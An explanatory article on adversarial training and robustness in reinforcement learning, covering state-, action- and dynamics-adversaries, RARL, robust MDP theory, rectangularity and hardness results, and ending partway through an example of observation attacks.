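# Adversarial training and robustness in reinforcement learning: what theory proves and what remains open

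## What do adversarial training and robustness mean in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, the environment returns a new situation and a numerical reward, and over many repetitions the agent adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have applied the method to games, robot control, driving and energy management. Most agents learn in a simulator, and they often fail when the real machine is heavier than the simulated one, when a sensor misreads, or when someone deliberately tampers with the input. Adversarial training tries to prevent such failures by adding an adversary, a second party that disturbs the agent during training to lower its reward. The agent should then gain robustness, which is the ability to keep earning an acceptable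 reward when conditions vary within a stated range. Whether adversarial training produces robustness, and over what range, is partly a mathematical question that requires a few definitions.

### Returns, policies and games

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, R, P, \rho_0, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $R$ is the reward function, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\rho_0$ is the distribution of the first state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of the same reward now. The process is called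 "Markov" because the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that it picks $a$ in state $s$. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action. The quantity that ordinary training tries to maximise is the expected discounted reward, or return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

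This is the average total reward over many runs, with later rewards counting for less. When no adversary is present it is the natural return. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the same expectation for runs that start in state $s$, and it obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, give as

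$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^\pi(s')\big]$$

The value of a state is the expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state. Many robustness proofs insert a worst-case choice into this recursion.

An adversary that acts in the same environment turns the problem into a game. In a zero-sum Markov game both players see the state $s$, the agent chooses $a$, the adversary chooses $b$, and the next state follows $P(s' \mid s, a, b)$. The agent receives $r$ and the adversary $-r$, so one side's gain is the other's loss. If the adversary plays by a rule $\nu$, the value of a state is

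$$V^{\pi,\nu}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t, b_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

and, writing $J(\pi,\nu)$ for the return over all starting states, a Nash equilibrium is a pair $(\pi^*, \nu^*)$ such that for every other $\pi$ and $\nu$

$$J(\pi, \nu^*) \le J(\pi^*, \nu^*) \le J(\pi^*, \nu)$$

At an equilibrium, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, and it makes no difference which side commits first, since $\max_\pi \min_\nu J = \min_\nu \max_\pi J$. The review *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that two-player zero-sum games are sure to have an equilibrium only if the players may randomise. In rock, paper, scissors, for example, a player who always picks rock loses every round to an opponent who has noticed, while one who picks at random breaks even on average.

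One more measure comes up throughout the subject. The total variation distance between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a |p(a) - q(a)|$$

The total variation distance between two probability distributions runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when no outcome is possible under both. If an agent steers left with probability 0.9 on a true reading and 0.6 on a false one, and otherwise steers right, the distance between its two action distributions is 0.3.

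### Three places where an adversary can act

The adversary may corrupt what the agent sees. In the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP, of Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, it replaces the true state $s$ by a false observation $\nu(s)$ from a perturbation set $B(s)$. A typical set contains every reading in which no coordinate is off by more than some $\epsilon$. The agent acts on the false reading, while the environment moves on from the true state. Their example is a car that plans its route from a faulty GPS position and drives into a wall. The objective is

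$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu:\,\nu(s) \in B(s)} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t))$$

Alternatively the adversary leaves the observation alone and interferes with the action, as a failing motor might. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) treats two versions. In the probabilistic one the adversary seizes control at each step with probability $\alpha$, which gives

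$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\nu} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad a_t \sim (1-\alpha)\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t) + \alpha\,\nu(\cdot \mid s_t)$$

In the noisy version, the environment executes a blend of the two players' actions at every step, with $\alpha$ as the adversary's share. Both versions reduce to the ordinary MDP at $\alpha = 0$. The probabilistic version always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the noisy version in general requires a random one. The mixture in the formula moves the distribution of executed actions by at most $\alpha$ in total variation distance, and *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) notes the similarity to uncertainty sets that use that distance.

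Finally, the adversary may change the environment itself. A robust MDP has an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible transition probabilities and rewards, from which the adversary takes the worst:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{(P,R) \in \mathcal{U}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

This is the natural model for a robot whose mass or friction differs from the simulator's. The problem is NP-hard for an arbitrary set $\mathcal{U}$, as Xu and colleagues recall, so most theoretical work is limited to sets with a convenient structure.

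All three objectives take a maximum over policies of a minimum over disturbances, and all three are called robust reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing the settings. In a robust MDP, the environment is altered but the agent sees its true state, while in an SA-MDP only the agent's observation of the state is altered. The SA-MDP also differs from an ordinary Markov game, in which both players see the true state. As Schott and colleagues note, a false observation does harm only if it changes the agent's decision, whereas altered dynamics affect the rest of the run whatever the agent decides. A result about one kind of adversary therefore does not apply to another without further argument.

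### Training against an attacker: the RARL procedure

Methods that aim at these objectives fall into two families. Attack-driven methods train the agent on trajectories collected while an adversary disturbs it. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) proposed the best-known example, RARL, for simulated robots. It builds on an idea from control theory that an error in the model acts like an extra force. For instance, higher friction than expected resembles a push against the direction of motion at each point of contact. The adversary therefore applies forces to the robot's body. It pushes the torso and both feet of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running figure in the MuJoCo physics simulator, but only the foot of the one-legged Hopper.

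The algorithm begins with two neural networks, one for the agent's policy and one for the adversary's, both with random parameters. It freezes the adversary, runs a batch of trajectories in which both players act, and uses the agent's actions and rewards to improve its policy with TRPO, an optimiser that limits how far a policy may move in one update. After a fixed number of updates, it freezes the agent and uses new trajectories to train the adversary with the same optimiser, giving it the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The two phases alternate for a set number of rounds, then the user keeps the agent and may discard the adversary. Pinto and colleagues let the adversary learn because an agent that always faces the same opponent could overfit to it. The user also sets a limit on the adversary's force. A limit of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning, while too high a limit lets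 the adversary always stop the agent from doing the task, which leaves the agent nothing to learn.

"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" (RARL) trained 50 policies from different random seeds for each of five simulated tasks and compared its method with plain TRPO. With no disturbance at test time, RARL had the higher average reward on four tasks and showed no real difference on the easy pendulum task. RARL's best single policy scored higher than the baseline's on HalfCheetah (5,444 against 5,093) and Walker2d (5,854 against 5,418), but slightly lower on Swimmer (354 against 358) and Hopper (3,590 against 3,614). RARL policies also performed better against new adversaries trained to disrupt each finished, frozen policy. In a further test, the experimenters varied the mass of the torso or pendulum and the friction with the ground, neither of which an adversary had changed during training,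 and RARL earned more reward for most combinations.

That last test is the most interesting because the agent had trained against forces but also became more tolerant of different masses. However, it covered only two physical parameters, a few tasks and one simulator. The new adversaries also pushed in much the same way as those in training. The results made a good case for trying the method, and later work often started from RARL, though Xu and colleagues already describe a successor that trains more stably.

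### Training with a penalty, and what the penalty measures

The other family needs no attacker during training. It adds a term to the ordinary loss,

$$L_{\text{ordinary}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{robust}}$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets how much robustness counts relative to reward. In the method of Zhang and colleagues the extra term asks how far the agent's action distribution can move when the observation moves within $B(s)$, that is, for the largest value of $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s))$ over all $\hat s$ in $B(s)$; in practice they use a related divergence that is easier to compute. A policy with a small penalty behaves almost the same on the true and the false reading. Software can compute guaranteed limits on a network's output for a whole range of inputs, so the penalty requires no additional runs in the environment. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026),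 in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give this saving as the main reason to prefer the family, because a learned attacker has to collect trajectories of its own. The price is that a penalty of this kind looks at one state at a time and leaves out how small errors add up along a run.

Zhang and colleagues justified their penalty with a theorem that the value an attack can remove is at most a constant times the largest such distance. The theorem limits the performance gap, which is the natural return (the return without an adversary) minus the worst-case return (the return against the strongest allowed adversary). A policy with a small gap can still have a low worst-case return, so the gap is not the same as robustness, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose policy A earns 10 with or without an adversary, while policy B earns 100 undisturbed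 and 70 under the strongest attack. A has no gap, but B earns more in both cases. An agent that ignores its observations has a gap of exactly zero against any observation adversary, because a false reading cannot change what it does, but it will usually perform very badly.

Experiments show the same pattern. Andam and colleagues trained agents on HalfCheetah by several methods and then attacked them. The methods included Radial, which penalises an upper bound on the loss under attack, and their own RaC-SA, which adjusts $\lambda$ during training according to how large a gap the user will tolerate. The table lists their figures alongside those for the invented case.

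| Policy | Natural return | Lowest return under attack | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (invented) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B (invented) | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Radial, HalfCheetah | 4,053.8 | 4,028.1 | 25.7 |
| RaC-SA, HalfCheetah | 4,983.1 | 4,801.8 | 181.3 |

Radial's gap is about a seventh of RaC-SA's, but its return under attack is nearly 800 points lower, so anyone who has to deploy one of the two would pick RaC-SA. A bound on the gap is therefore useful only when the natural return is also high. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026), by the same team, uses separate training objectives for the two aims. One maximises an estimate of the worst-case return, and two others shrink the gap between the returns.

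### Why the theory of image classifiers does not carry over

Adversarial training came to reinforcement learning from image recognition, where a change to a picture too slight to notice can make a neural network misclassify it. The remedy there is to train on the worst version of each picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

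Here $D$ is a fixed collection of pictures $x$ with labels $y$, $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, $\delta$ is the disturbance and $L$ is the loss. Altering one picture does not affect the others, so the inner maximisation, though it may be hard, is a separate small problem for each picture. The collection also does not change when the classifier does.

None of this holds for an agent. A disturbance at one step changes which states come afterwards, so modest harm accumulates. If an adversary can make a walking robot fall with a probability of 1 per cent at each step, the robot has about a 13 per cent chance of still standing after 200 steps. The adversary can also plan. When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces its own decision process, with the agent's losses as its rewards, and it may benefit from a step that is harmless now but leads to a fall later. An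 attack that only looks for the worst action at each step will miss such plans. The data also change during training, because every update of the agent changes the states it visits and every update of the adversary changes them again.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, argue that because of this accumulation, an attack of fixed strength tends to be either so destructive that the agent learns little or too weak to teach it anything. Early attempts to copy adversarial training from image recognition did badly. Zhang and colleagues found that adding attacked states to the training data made learning unstable in most environments or brought little robustness against strong attacks. They cite an earlier experiment on the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to +21. Adversarial training raised the agent's score under attack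 from −21, which means losing every point, to −5, which is still a loss.

### What a formal link has to show

Experiments like those of 2017 test the trained agent under a few conditions. A proof that adversarial training yields robustness would have to cover the four steps between the two.

1. The game that the training solves must correspond to robustness against a stated set of disturbances. In RARL the adversary pushes on the body, while the user cares about mass and friction. Pinto and colleagues call the passage from one to the other a hypothesis, and they support it by experiment alone.

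2. A best policy for that game must exist. Every finite MDP has one, but Zhang and colleagues construct a small SA-MDP in which no policy is best in all states at once.

3. The training must reach that policy. An equilibrium is a statement about all possible strategies, whereas an algorithm takes gradient steps on two neural networks and may stop elsewhere or go round in circles. Theorem and program can also part ways. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) proves a lower bound on a driving policy's return in real traffic, but the practical algorithm optimises a more tractable stand-in for the bound.

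4. The result must hold beyond the training data and beyond the training adversary. An agent learns from finitely many trajectories, and a learned adversary is only an approximation to the strongest one. In their importance-sampling paper, Andam and colleagues found that the settings which produce the strongest attacker against one agent often produce a feeble one against another. They therefore tested each agent against 2,328 attackers, where earlier work had typically used between 30 and 200. A worst-case return measured against too few attackers comes out too high, and the agent looks more robust than it is.

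## When does beating an adversary amount to robustness against changed dynamics?

The worst-case return against an adversary is a lower bound on the return under any dynamics that the adversary's permitted moves can reproduce, but it guarantees nothing under other changes. For example, training against pushes gives a guarantee about a heavier body only if some permitted push has the same effect as the extra weight. The theory of robust MDPs makes this precise. Satia and Lave began the theory in 1973, and it took its present form in the early 2000s, when Iyengar, in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), and Nilim and El Ghaoui, working independently, studied how to plan when transition probabilities are estimated from limited data.

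### The robust Bellman equation

Iyengar gives the adversary a set $\mathcal{U}(s,a)$ of probability distributions for every state $s$ and action $a$. Each time the agent takes $a$ in $s$, the adversary picks a distribution $p$ from that set and the next state follows $p$. The best worst-case value then satisfies the ordinary Bellman equation with one extra minimum:

$$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

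To solve it, start with any guess $v$ for the values of the states, insert it on the right-hand side, and take the result, written $Tv$, as the next guess. This works because $T$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two guesses closer together. Take two guesses $v$ and $w$ that differ by at most $d$ in any state. For a fixed action and a fixed $p$, the two right-hand sides differ by a weighted average of discounted differences, which is at most $\gamma d$. If every number in a list moves by at most $\gamma d$, then the smallest and the largest also move by at most $\gamma d$, so neither the minimum over $p$ nor the maximum over $a$ can widen the difference. Hence

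$$\max_s |Tv(s) - Tw(s)| \;\le\; \gamma \, \max_s |v(s) - w(s)|$$

Repeated insertion therefore converges to a single solution from any starting point. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 rounds bring the error below 1 per cent of its initial size.

For many sets, the extra minimum takes little computation. Iyengar's set contains every distribution within a certain relative entropy of the one estimated from data, with the limit set so that the true distribution is included with a chosen confidence. On random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, the robust and ordinary methods both needed roughly 150 rounds, but each round of the robust method took nearly twice as long. In small simulated stopping problems, policies built for 95 per cent confidence lost about 15 per cent of the value under the estimated probabilities, but their worst-case value was more than 2.5 times that of the ordinary policy.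 Iyengar calls these experiments preliminary.

Nilim and El Ghaoui had written down a similar recursion for an aircraft-routing problem. Iyengar objected that they had not shown its solution to be the true worst-case value, because that depends on whether the sets are rectangular, which they did not discuss. A set is rectangular if the adversary's choice at one state and action does not limit its choices anywhere else. Grand-Clément points out in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) that the contraction argument does not need rectangularity. The recursion converges for any compact set, but if the set is not rectangular, it may converge to the wrong value.

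One of his examples shows how. A single unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 governs two states, the agent starts in either with equal probability, and only the first reward counts. In the first state the best action pays $1-p$ on average. In the second the agent can take 0 for certain or gamble for an average of $2p-1$. An agent that gambles half the time earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}(2p-1) = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

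whatever $p$ is. The recursion handles each state separately, so it assumes $p=1$ in the first state and $p=0$ in the second and arrives at a value of 0. No single $p$ could do that much damage.

### Who moves first

A rectangular robust MDP is a zero-sum Markov game in different notation. As *Beyond discounted returns* (2023) explains, the uncertainty set is the adversary's set of actions. When the agent's policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary MDP. This requires rectangularity, because in an MDP the decision in one state never restricts the decision in another.

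The game still depends on what the adversary knows when it moves. In the sets above, it has a separate choice for every pair of state and action. Grand-Clément relates such sets to games of perfect information: the agent moves first, and the adversary sees the action before replying. Randomising cannot help the agent here. A random choice earns the average of the actions' worst cases,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

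and an average is never higher than its largest term, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

A wider class of models requires independence only between states. Each element of $\mathcal{U}_s$ is then a list with one distribution for each action, and the adversary must pick a list before the agent's action is drawn. The adversary may know the agent's action probabilities but not the action itself, so the agent may gain by randomizing, as in rock, paper, scissors.

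Grand-Clément gives a small example with discount factor 1/2, in which the adversary chooses a probability $p$. From the start state, action 1 succeeds with probability $p$ and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 succeeds with probability $1-p$ and gives a reward of 2. Success ends the task, and failure leaves the agent in the same state with no reward. An agent that always takes action 1 gets no reward if $p=0$, and one that always takes action 2 gets none if $p=1$. The best policy takes action 1 with probability $\sqrt{3}-1$, about 0.73, and guarantees a return of about 0.85. If the adversary could set the two success probabilities separately, it would set both to zero, and no policy could guarantee a positive return. Modeling an adversary that chooses per state as one that chooses per state and action is therefore safe, but it can reduce the guaranteed return to zero.

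For sets that are closed, bounded, convex and independent between states, Grand-Clément proves that

$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, P) = \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}} \max_\pi J(\pi, P)$$

where $J(\pi,P)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under transition probabilities $P$. An equilibrium exists, and the agent needs no memory of earlier steps to play its part. The classical minimax theorem does not give this directly, because the return is not concave in the policy or convex in the transition probabilities. The proof applies the theorem one state at a time, with the values of later states held fixed, where the expression is linear in each player's choice. Rectangularity allows it to combine the separate solutions into one.

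### Which changed dynamics a push can imitate

In RARL both players see the state and act at the same moment. The adversary picks a force $b$ of size at most $f$, or a distribution $\nu$ over such forces, without seeing the agent's action. The corresponding uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{U}_s = \Big\{ \big(\mathbb{E}_{b \sim \nu}\, P(\cdot \mid s, a, b)\big)_{a \in A} \;:\; \nu \text{ a distribution over forces with } \|b\| \le f \Big\}$$

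with rewards altered in the same way. It is a set chosen per state, since one choice of $\nu$ fixes the transitions for all the agent's actions there, and the choice in one state does not restrict the next. The theorems above assume finitely many states, so strictly they cover a discretised version of the robot.

Whether a heavier body belongs to this set is a question of mechanics. Suppose a body of mass $m$, driven by a motor force $F$, gains mass $\Delta m$. Its acceleration falls from $F/m$ to $F/(m+\Delta m)$. The original body would slow down equally under an opposing push of

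$$F \cdot \frac{\Delta m}{m + \Delta m}$$

If a motor that delivers at most 10 newtons drives a 1 kg body, imitating a 25% increase in mass takes a push of at most 2 newtons. An adversary limited to 2 newtons can therefore imitate any mass from 1 to 1.25 kg, provided that it can push at the right point and knows the motor's force $F$. It can work out $F$ if the agent's policy is deterministic and fixed. If the policy is random, the adversary would have to see the action first, which RARL does not allow, so it may be unable to imitate the heavier body.

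The set leaves out many other changes in dynamics. In Hopper, the adversary pushes only on the foot, which in general does not move the robot as a heavier torso would. The game therefore does not imply the tolerance of changed torso mass that Pinto and colleagues observed in experiments. A slow sensor or a joint that wears out also falls outside the set when the next state depends on something that the current state does not record. But the adversary can also reverse its push at every step, which no fixed mass or friction coefficient could do, so the agent also prepares for dynamics that it will never meet.

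Pinto and colleagues say they want a high conditional value at risk, which is the average return over the worst fraction of possible transition functions, rather than a high return in the single worst case. They use the force limit as a proxy for the size of that fraction. A larger limit should correspond to a smaller fraction, but they do not derive which limit corresponds to which fraction. They also mention a more direct approach, in which the adversary may change the friction or the mass during a run. This would put those parameters into the uncertainty set by construction, but would require deciding in advance which parameters matter.

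### Adversaries that interfere with the action

The match between adversary and uncertainty set is exact in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, whose two models reduce to Markov games. In the probabilistic model the adversary's action $b$ replaces the agent's action $a$ with probability $\alpha$, so the game has transitions

$$P'(s' \mid s,a,b) = (1-\alpha)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \alpha\,P(s' \mid s,b)$$

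and rewards mixed in the same proportions. In the noisy model the environment executes a blend of the two actions:

$$P'(s' \mid s,a,b) = P\big(s' \mid s,\, (1-\alpha)a + \alpha b\big)$$

The probabilistic model always has a deterministic optimal policy because the first formula is a sum of one term that depends only on $a$ and another that depends only on $b$. The agent's best action is therefore the same whatever the adversary does, so the order of moves doesn't matter and the agent gains nothing by randomizing. The separation also simplifies computation when the states can be listed in a table. The paper's algorithm finds the agent's best reply to a fixed adversary, then improves the adversary by looking one step ahead and ignoring the agent's action. Each round shrinks the bound on the distance to the equilibrium value by a factor of $\gamma$.

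In the noisy model, the effect of the agent's action depends on the adversary's action. Suppose a vehicle steers to a position between −1 and 1, an obstacle stands at 0, and the reward is the distance from the obstacle. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the executed position is $(a+b)/2$. If the agent always steers to the same $a$, the adversary chooses $b=-a$ and the vehicle hits the obstacle. If the agent chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average distance is 1/2 whatever the adversary does.

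The paper also writes the probabilistic model as a robust MDP. Its uncertainty set consists of the mixtures $(1-\alpha)P + \alpha P^{\nu}$, where $P^{\nu}$ denotes the transitions that another policy $\nu$ would produce, together with the matching rewards. The set is convex and rectangular, so an optimal policy for the game is also optimal for the worst model in the set. But the set contains only disturbances that the agent's own actions could produce. The guarantee therefore does not cover a gust of wind that can carry a drone somewhere no motor command could take it from its current position.

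### A cliff path and an inland path

In the following example, the probabilistic adversary changes the best decision. An agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ commits at the start to one of two paths. The cliff path gives a reward of 1 per step, but a wrong move ends the episode with no reward for that step. The inland path gives 0.7 per step, and a wrong move loses only that step's reward. With no adversary, the cliff path is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and the inland path $0.7/(1-0.9) = 7$, so the agent should take the cliff path.

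Now let the adversary choose the action with probability 0.1 at each step. It will always make the wrong move, because any other choice leaves the agent better off. The robust Bellman equation gives

$$V_{\text{cliff}} = 0.9\,(1 + 0.9\,V_{\text{cliff}}) \;\Rightarrow\; V_{\text{cliff}} = \frac{0.9}{0.19} \approx 4.74$$

$$V_{\text{inland}} = 0.9 \times 0.7 + 0.9\,V_{\text{inland}} \;\Rightarrow\; V_{\text{inland}} = \frac{0.63}{0.1} = 6.3$$

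The inland path is now better because a mistake there loses only one reward. A mistake on the cliff also loses all later rewards, as if the discount factor had fallen from 0.9 to 0.81. The table shows the same calculation for other values of $\alpha$.

| Adversary's share $\alpha$ | Cliff path | Inland path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 7.00 |
| 0.02 | 8.31 | 6.86 |
| 0.05 | 6.55 | 6.65 |
| 0.10 | 4.74 | 6.30 |
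| 0.20 | 2.86 | 5.60 |

The preferred path changes at $\alpha = 1/21$, a little under 5 per cent. An agent trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ when the real risk is 2 per cent takes the inland path, and its return is about 1.4 lower than it could have been.

The shape of the set matters as much as its size. If the adversary could shift 10 per cent of the probability to any outcome, including a fatal accident inland, the inland path would be worth $0.63/0.19$, or about 3.32. The cliff path would still be worth 4.74, so it would again be the better choice. Both adversaries have a budget of 10 per cent, but the optimal policies against them choose different paths.

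### Unknowns that do not change

Friction is a single number that stays constant, or nearly constant, from step to step and applies in every state. The set of models with friction between two limits is therefore not rectangular. Researchers usually enclose it in a rectangular set, where the adversary may choose a new friction in every state. The worst case over this larger set is still a valid lower bound, because the adversary can still choose a constant friction, but it can be pessimistic. In the two-state example above, the bound is 0 although the agent can guarantee 1/4.

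Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball and tells the agent first whether it is green, and later what colour it is. The same urn determines the probabilities at both stages. Using a rectangular set means treating the second stage as if it came from another urn with a different mixture, which is implausible because the ball has already been drawn.

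Pessimism also arises when the unknown dynamics are fixed, because an agent can learn them. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, one of two actions leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and the other to a state that gives 0, after which the agent returns to the start. The agent doesn't know which action is better, but the answer never changes. An agent without memory can do no better than choose at random each time, for a return of about 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. An agent with memory chooses at random once, sees the result, and chooses correctly from then on, for a return of about 4.29. If the adversary could swap the actions before every visit, memory would be useless and the guarantee would fall back to 2.37. The policies in RARL depend only on the current state, so an agent following them cannot identify the friction during an episode and adapt to it.

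Iyengar proves that an adversary that can choose new dynamics at every step does no more harm than one that must choose once, provided that the set of possible dynamics allows a separate choice for each state and action and the agent's policy depends only on the current state. *Beyond discounted returns* has a similar equivalence for agents with memory, when the set is convex and independent between states. The agent's loss therefore comes from enlarging the true set until it is rectangular and convex, not from letting the adversary change its choice over time. In the example with memory, the convex set includes dynamics under which both actions succeed half the time, which leave the agent nothing to learn.

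Iyengar advises comparing how soon the system returns to a state with how quickly conditions change. In a road network, a driver who returns to a junction after an hour may well find different delays, so it is reasonable to assume independent choices. In a data network, packets pass the same point again within a fraction of a second, before conditions have had time to change, so the assumption may be poor.

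### What remains tractable without rectangularity

Wiesemann and colleagues proved in 2013 that without rectangularity, even evaluating the worst-case return of a given policy is strongly NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, including convex polyhedral ones. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) notes that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can therefore approximate that return to within $\epsilon$ in time polynomial in the size of the problem and $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

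Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and colleagues that shows why the worst-case return can be hard to compute. The proof starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether some round trip through $n$ towns joined by one-way roads visits every town exactly once. Nobody knows a fast method for solving it. The towns become states, with no actions to choose and a reward of 1 in the home town only. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road and tries to keep the traveller away from home, but the probabilities of arriving at each town must also add up to one. This condition limits the average time between visits home to at most $n$ steps, so the return cannot fall below $1/(1-\gamma^n)$. The adversary can reach that bound exactly when the full round trip exists, so a method for computing the worst-case return would also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem. Without the condition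 on arrivals, which ties together the roads out of different towns, the adversary would face an ordinary MDP.

Researchers have looked for useful sets between the two extremes. In a factor model, every transition distribution is a known mixture of $r$ underlying factors, and the adversary chooses each factor independently, so one cause can affect many states. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* groups such sets with the rectangular ones, not with the hard general case. Grand-Clément also studies "lightning does not strike twice" sets, which limit how many times the transitions may depart from their usual values. If the agent can count the departures, it can add the count to the state and apply dynamic programming again.

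*Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies which uncertainty sets dynamic programming can handle. Grand-Clément's notes suggest that there are few beyond the rectangular ones, because rectangularity is, in a sense he makes precise, the weakest assumption under which the recursion works and one policy is optimal from every starting point. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) considers sets that contain all the transition probabilities within a given total distance of a reference model, measured by an $L_p$ norm over all states and actions together. The adversary therefore has a single budget, and damage in one state leaves less for the others. The paper shows that the hardness result does not apply to such sets and gives an efficient method for evaluating a policy, though finding the best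 policy is a further problem.

Uncertainty about friction alone is easier to handle than these results might suggest, because one can evaluate a fixed policy by computing its return for many friction values and taking the lowest. Finding the best policy is harder because the recursion no longer applies. Grand-Clément shows that even when only two models are possible, the best policy may have to remember what it has seen.

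## Is there a best policy when the adversary corrupts observations?

An adversary that falsifies observations can leave the agent with no single policy that is best from every starting state, even in a problem with only three states. Such a policy does exist when the agent sees its true state and the uncertainty set is rectangular. With false observations, a finite problem still has a best policy for any given distribution of the starting state, provided that the agent can remember what it has seen and done. A policy that is best from every starting state exists if no permitted false observation changes the best action, but that condition is very strong.

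### The strongest adversary solves an ordinary MDP

Zhang and colleagues assume that the adversary's rule $\nu$ depends only on the current state and does not change over time. If the agent's policy $\pi$ is also fixed, the agent is simply part of the environment, and the adversary's own decision problem is an ordinary MDP. Its action in state $s$ is the false observation $\hat s$ that it picks from $B(s)$, its reward is the agent's loss, and the next state follows

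$$\hat P(s' \mid s, \hat s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

A finite MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a strongest adversary exists and gains nothing by randomising. The agent's worst-case value, written $\tilde V^\pi$, satisfies

$$\tilde V^\pi(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V^\pi(s')\big]$$

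The right-hand side is a contraction for the same reason as in a robust MDP, so for any policy on a finite problem, applying it repeatedly converges to that policy's worst-case return.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the construction to an attacker that can also alter the true state, the action and the reward. It splits each time step into four moves, one for each item the attacker can change. The resulting MDP is only polynomially larger than the original, so planning an optimal attack takes polynomial time.

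Planning the defence is harder. The robust Bellman equation maximises over the agent's actions separately in each state, which is impossible here because the agent acts on observations, and one observation can stand for several true states. An action that helps in one of those states may do harm in another. McMahan and colleagues prove that computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard when the attacker can falsify observations, including when both sides use memoryless policies. If the attacker is purely hostile and can alter only states, actions and rewards, an optimal defence can be computed in polynomial time.

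A 10 by 10 grid with pools of lava illustrates both problems. The attacker can interfere only in two corner regions. The ordinary optimal route earns 3 over 20 steps. False observations lead the agent into the lava and reduce its return to −100, while direct control of its actions reduces it to −160. A route that passes between the two regions still earns 3 under the strongest attack, so robustness does not reduce the return in this grid.

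### Three states with no best policy

The example of Zhang and colleagues has no such route. Its three states form a ring, and in each of them the agent can stay or move on to the next. In state 1, moving pays 1 and staying pays 0. In states 2 and 3, staying pays 1 and moving pays 0. The discount factor is 0.99, and the adversary may show any of the three states at any time. (The transitions listed in the paper's appendix do not fit its rewards and its computed values. The version given here reproduces the values.)

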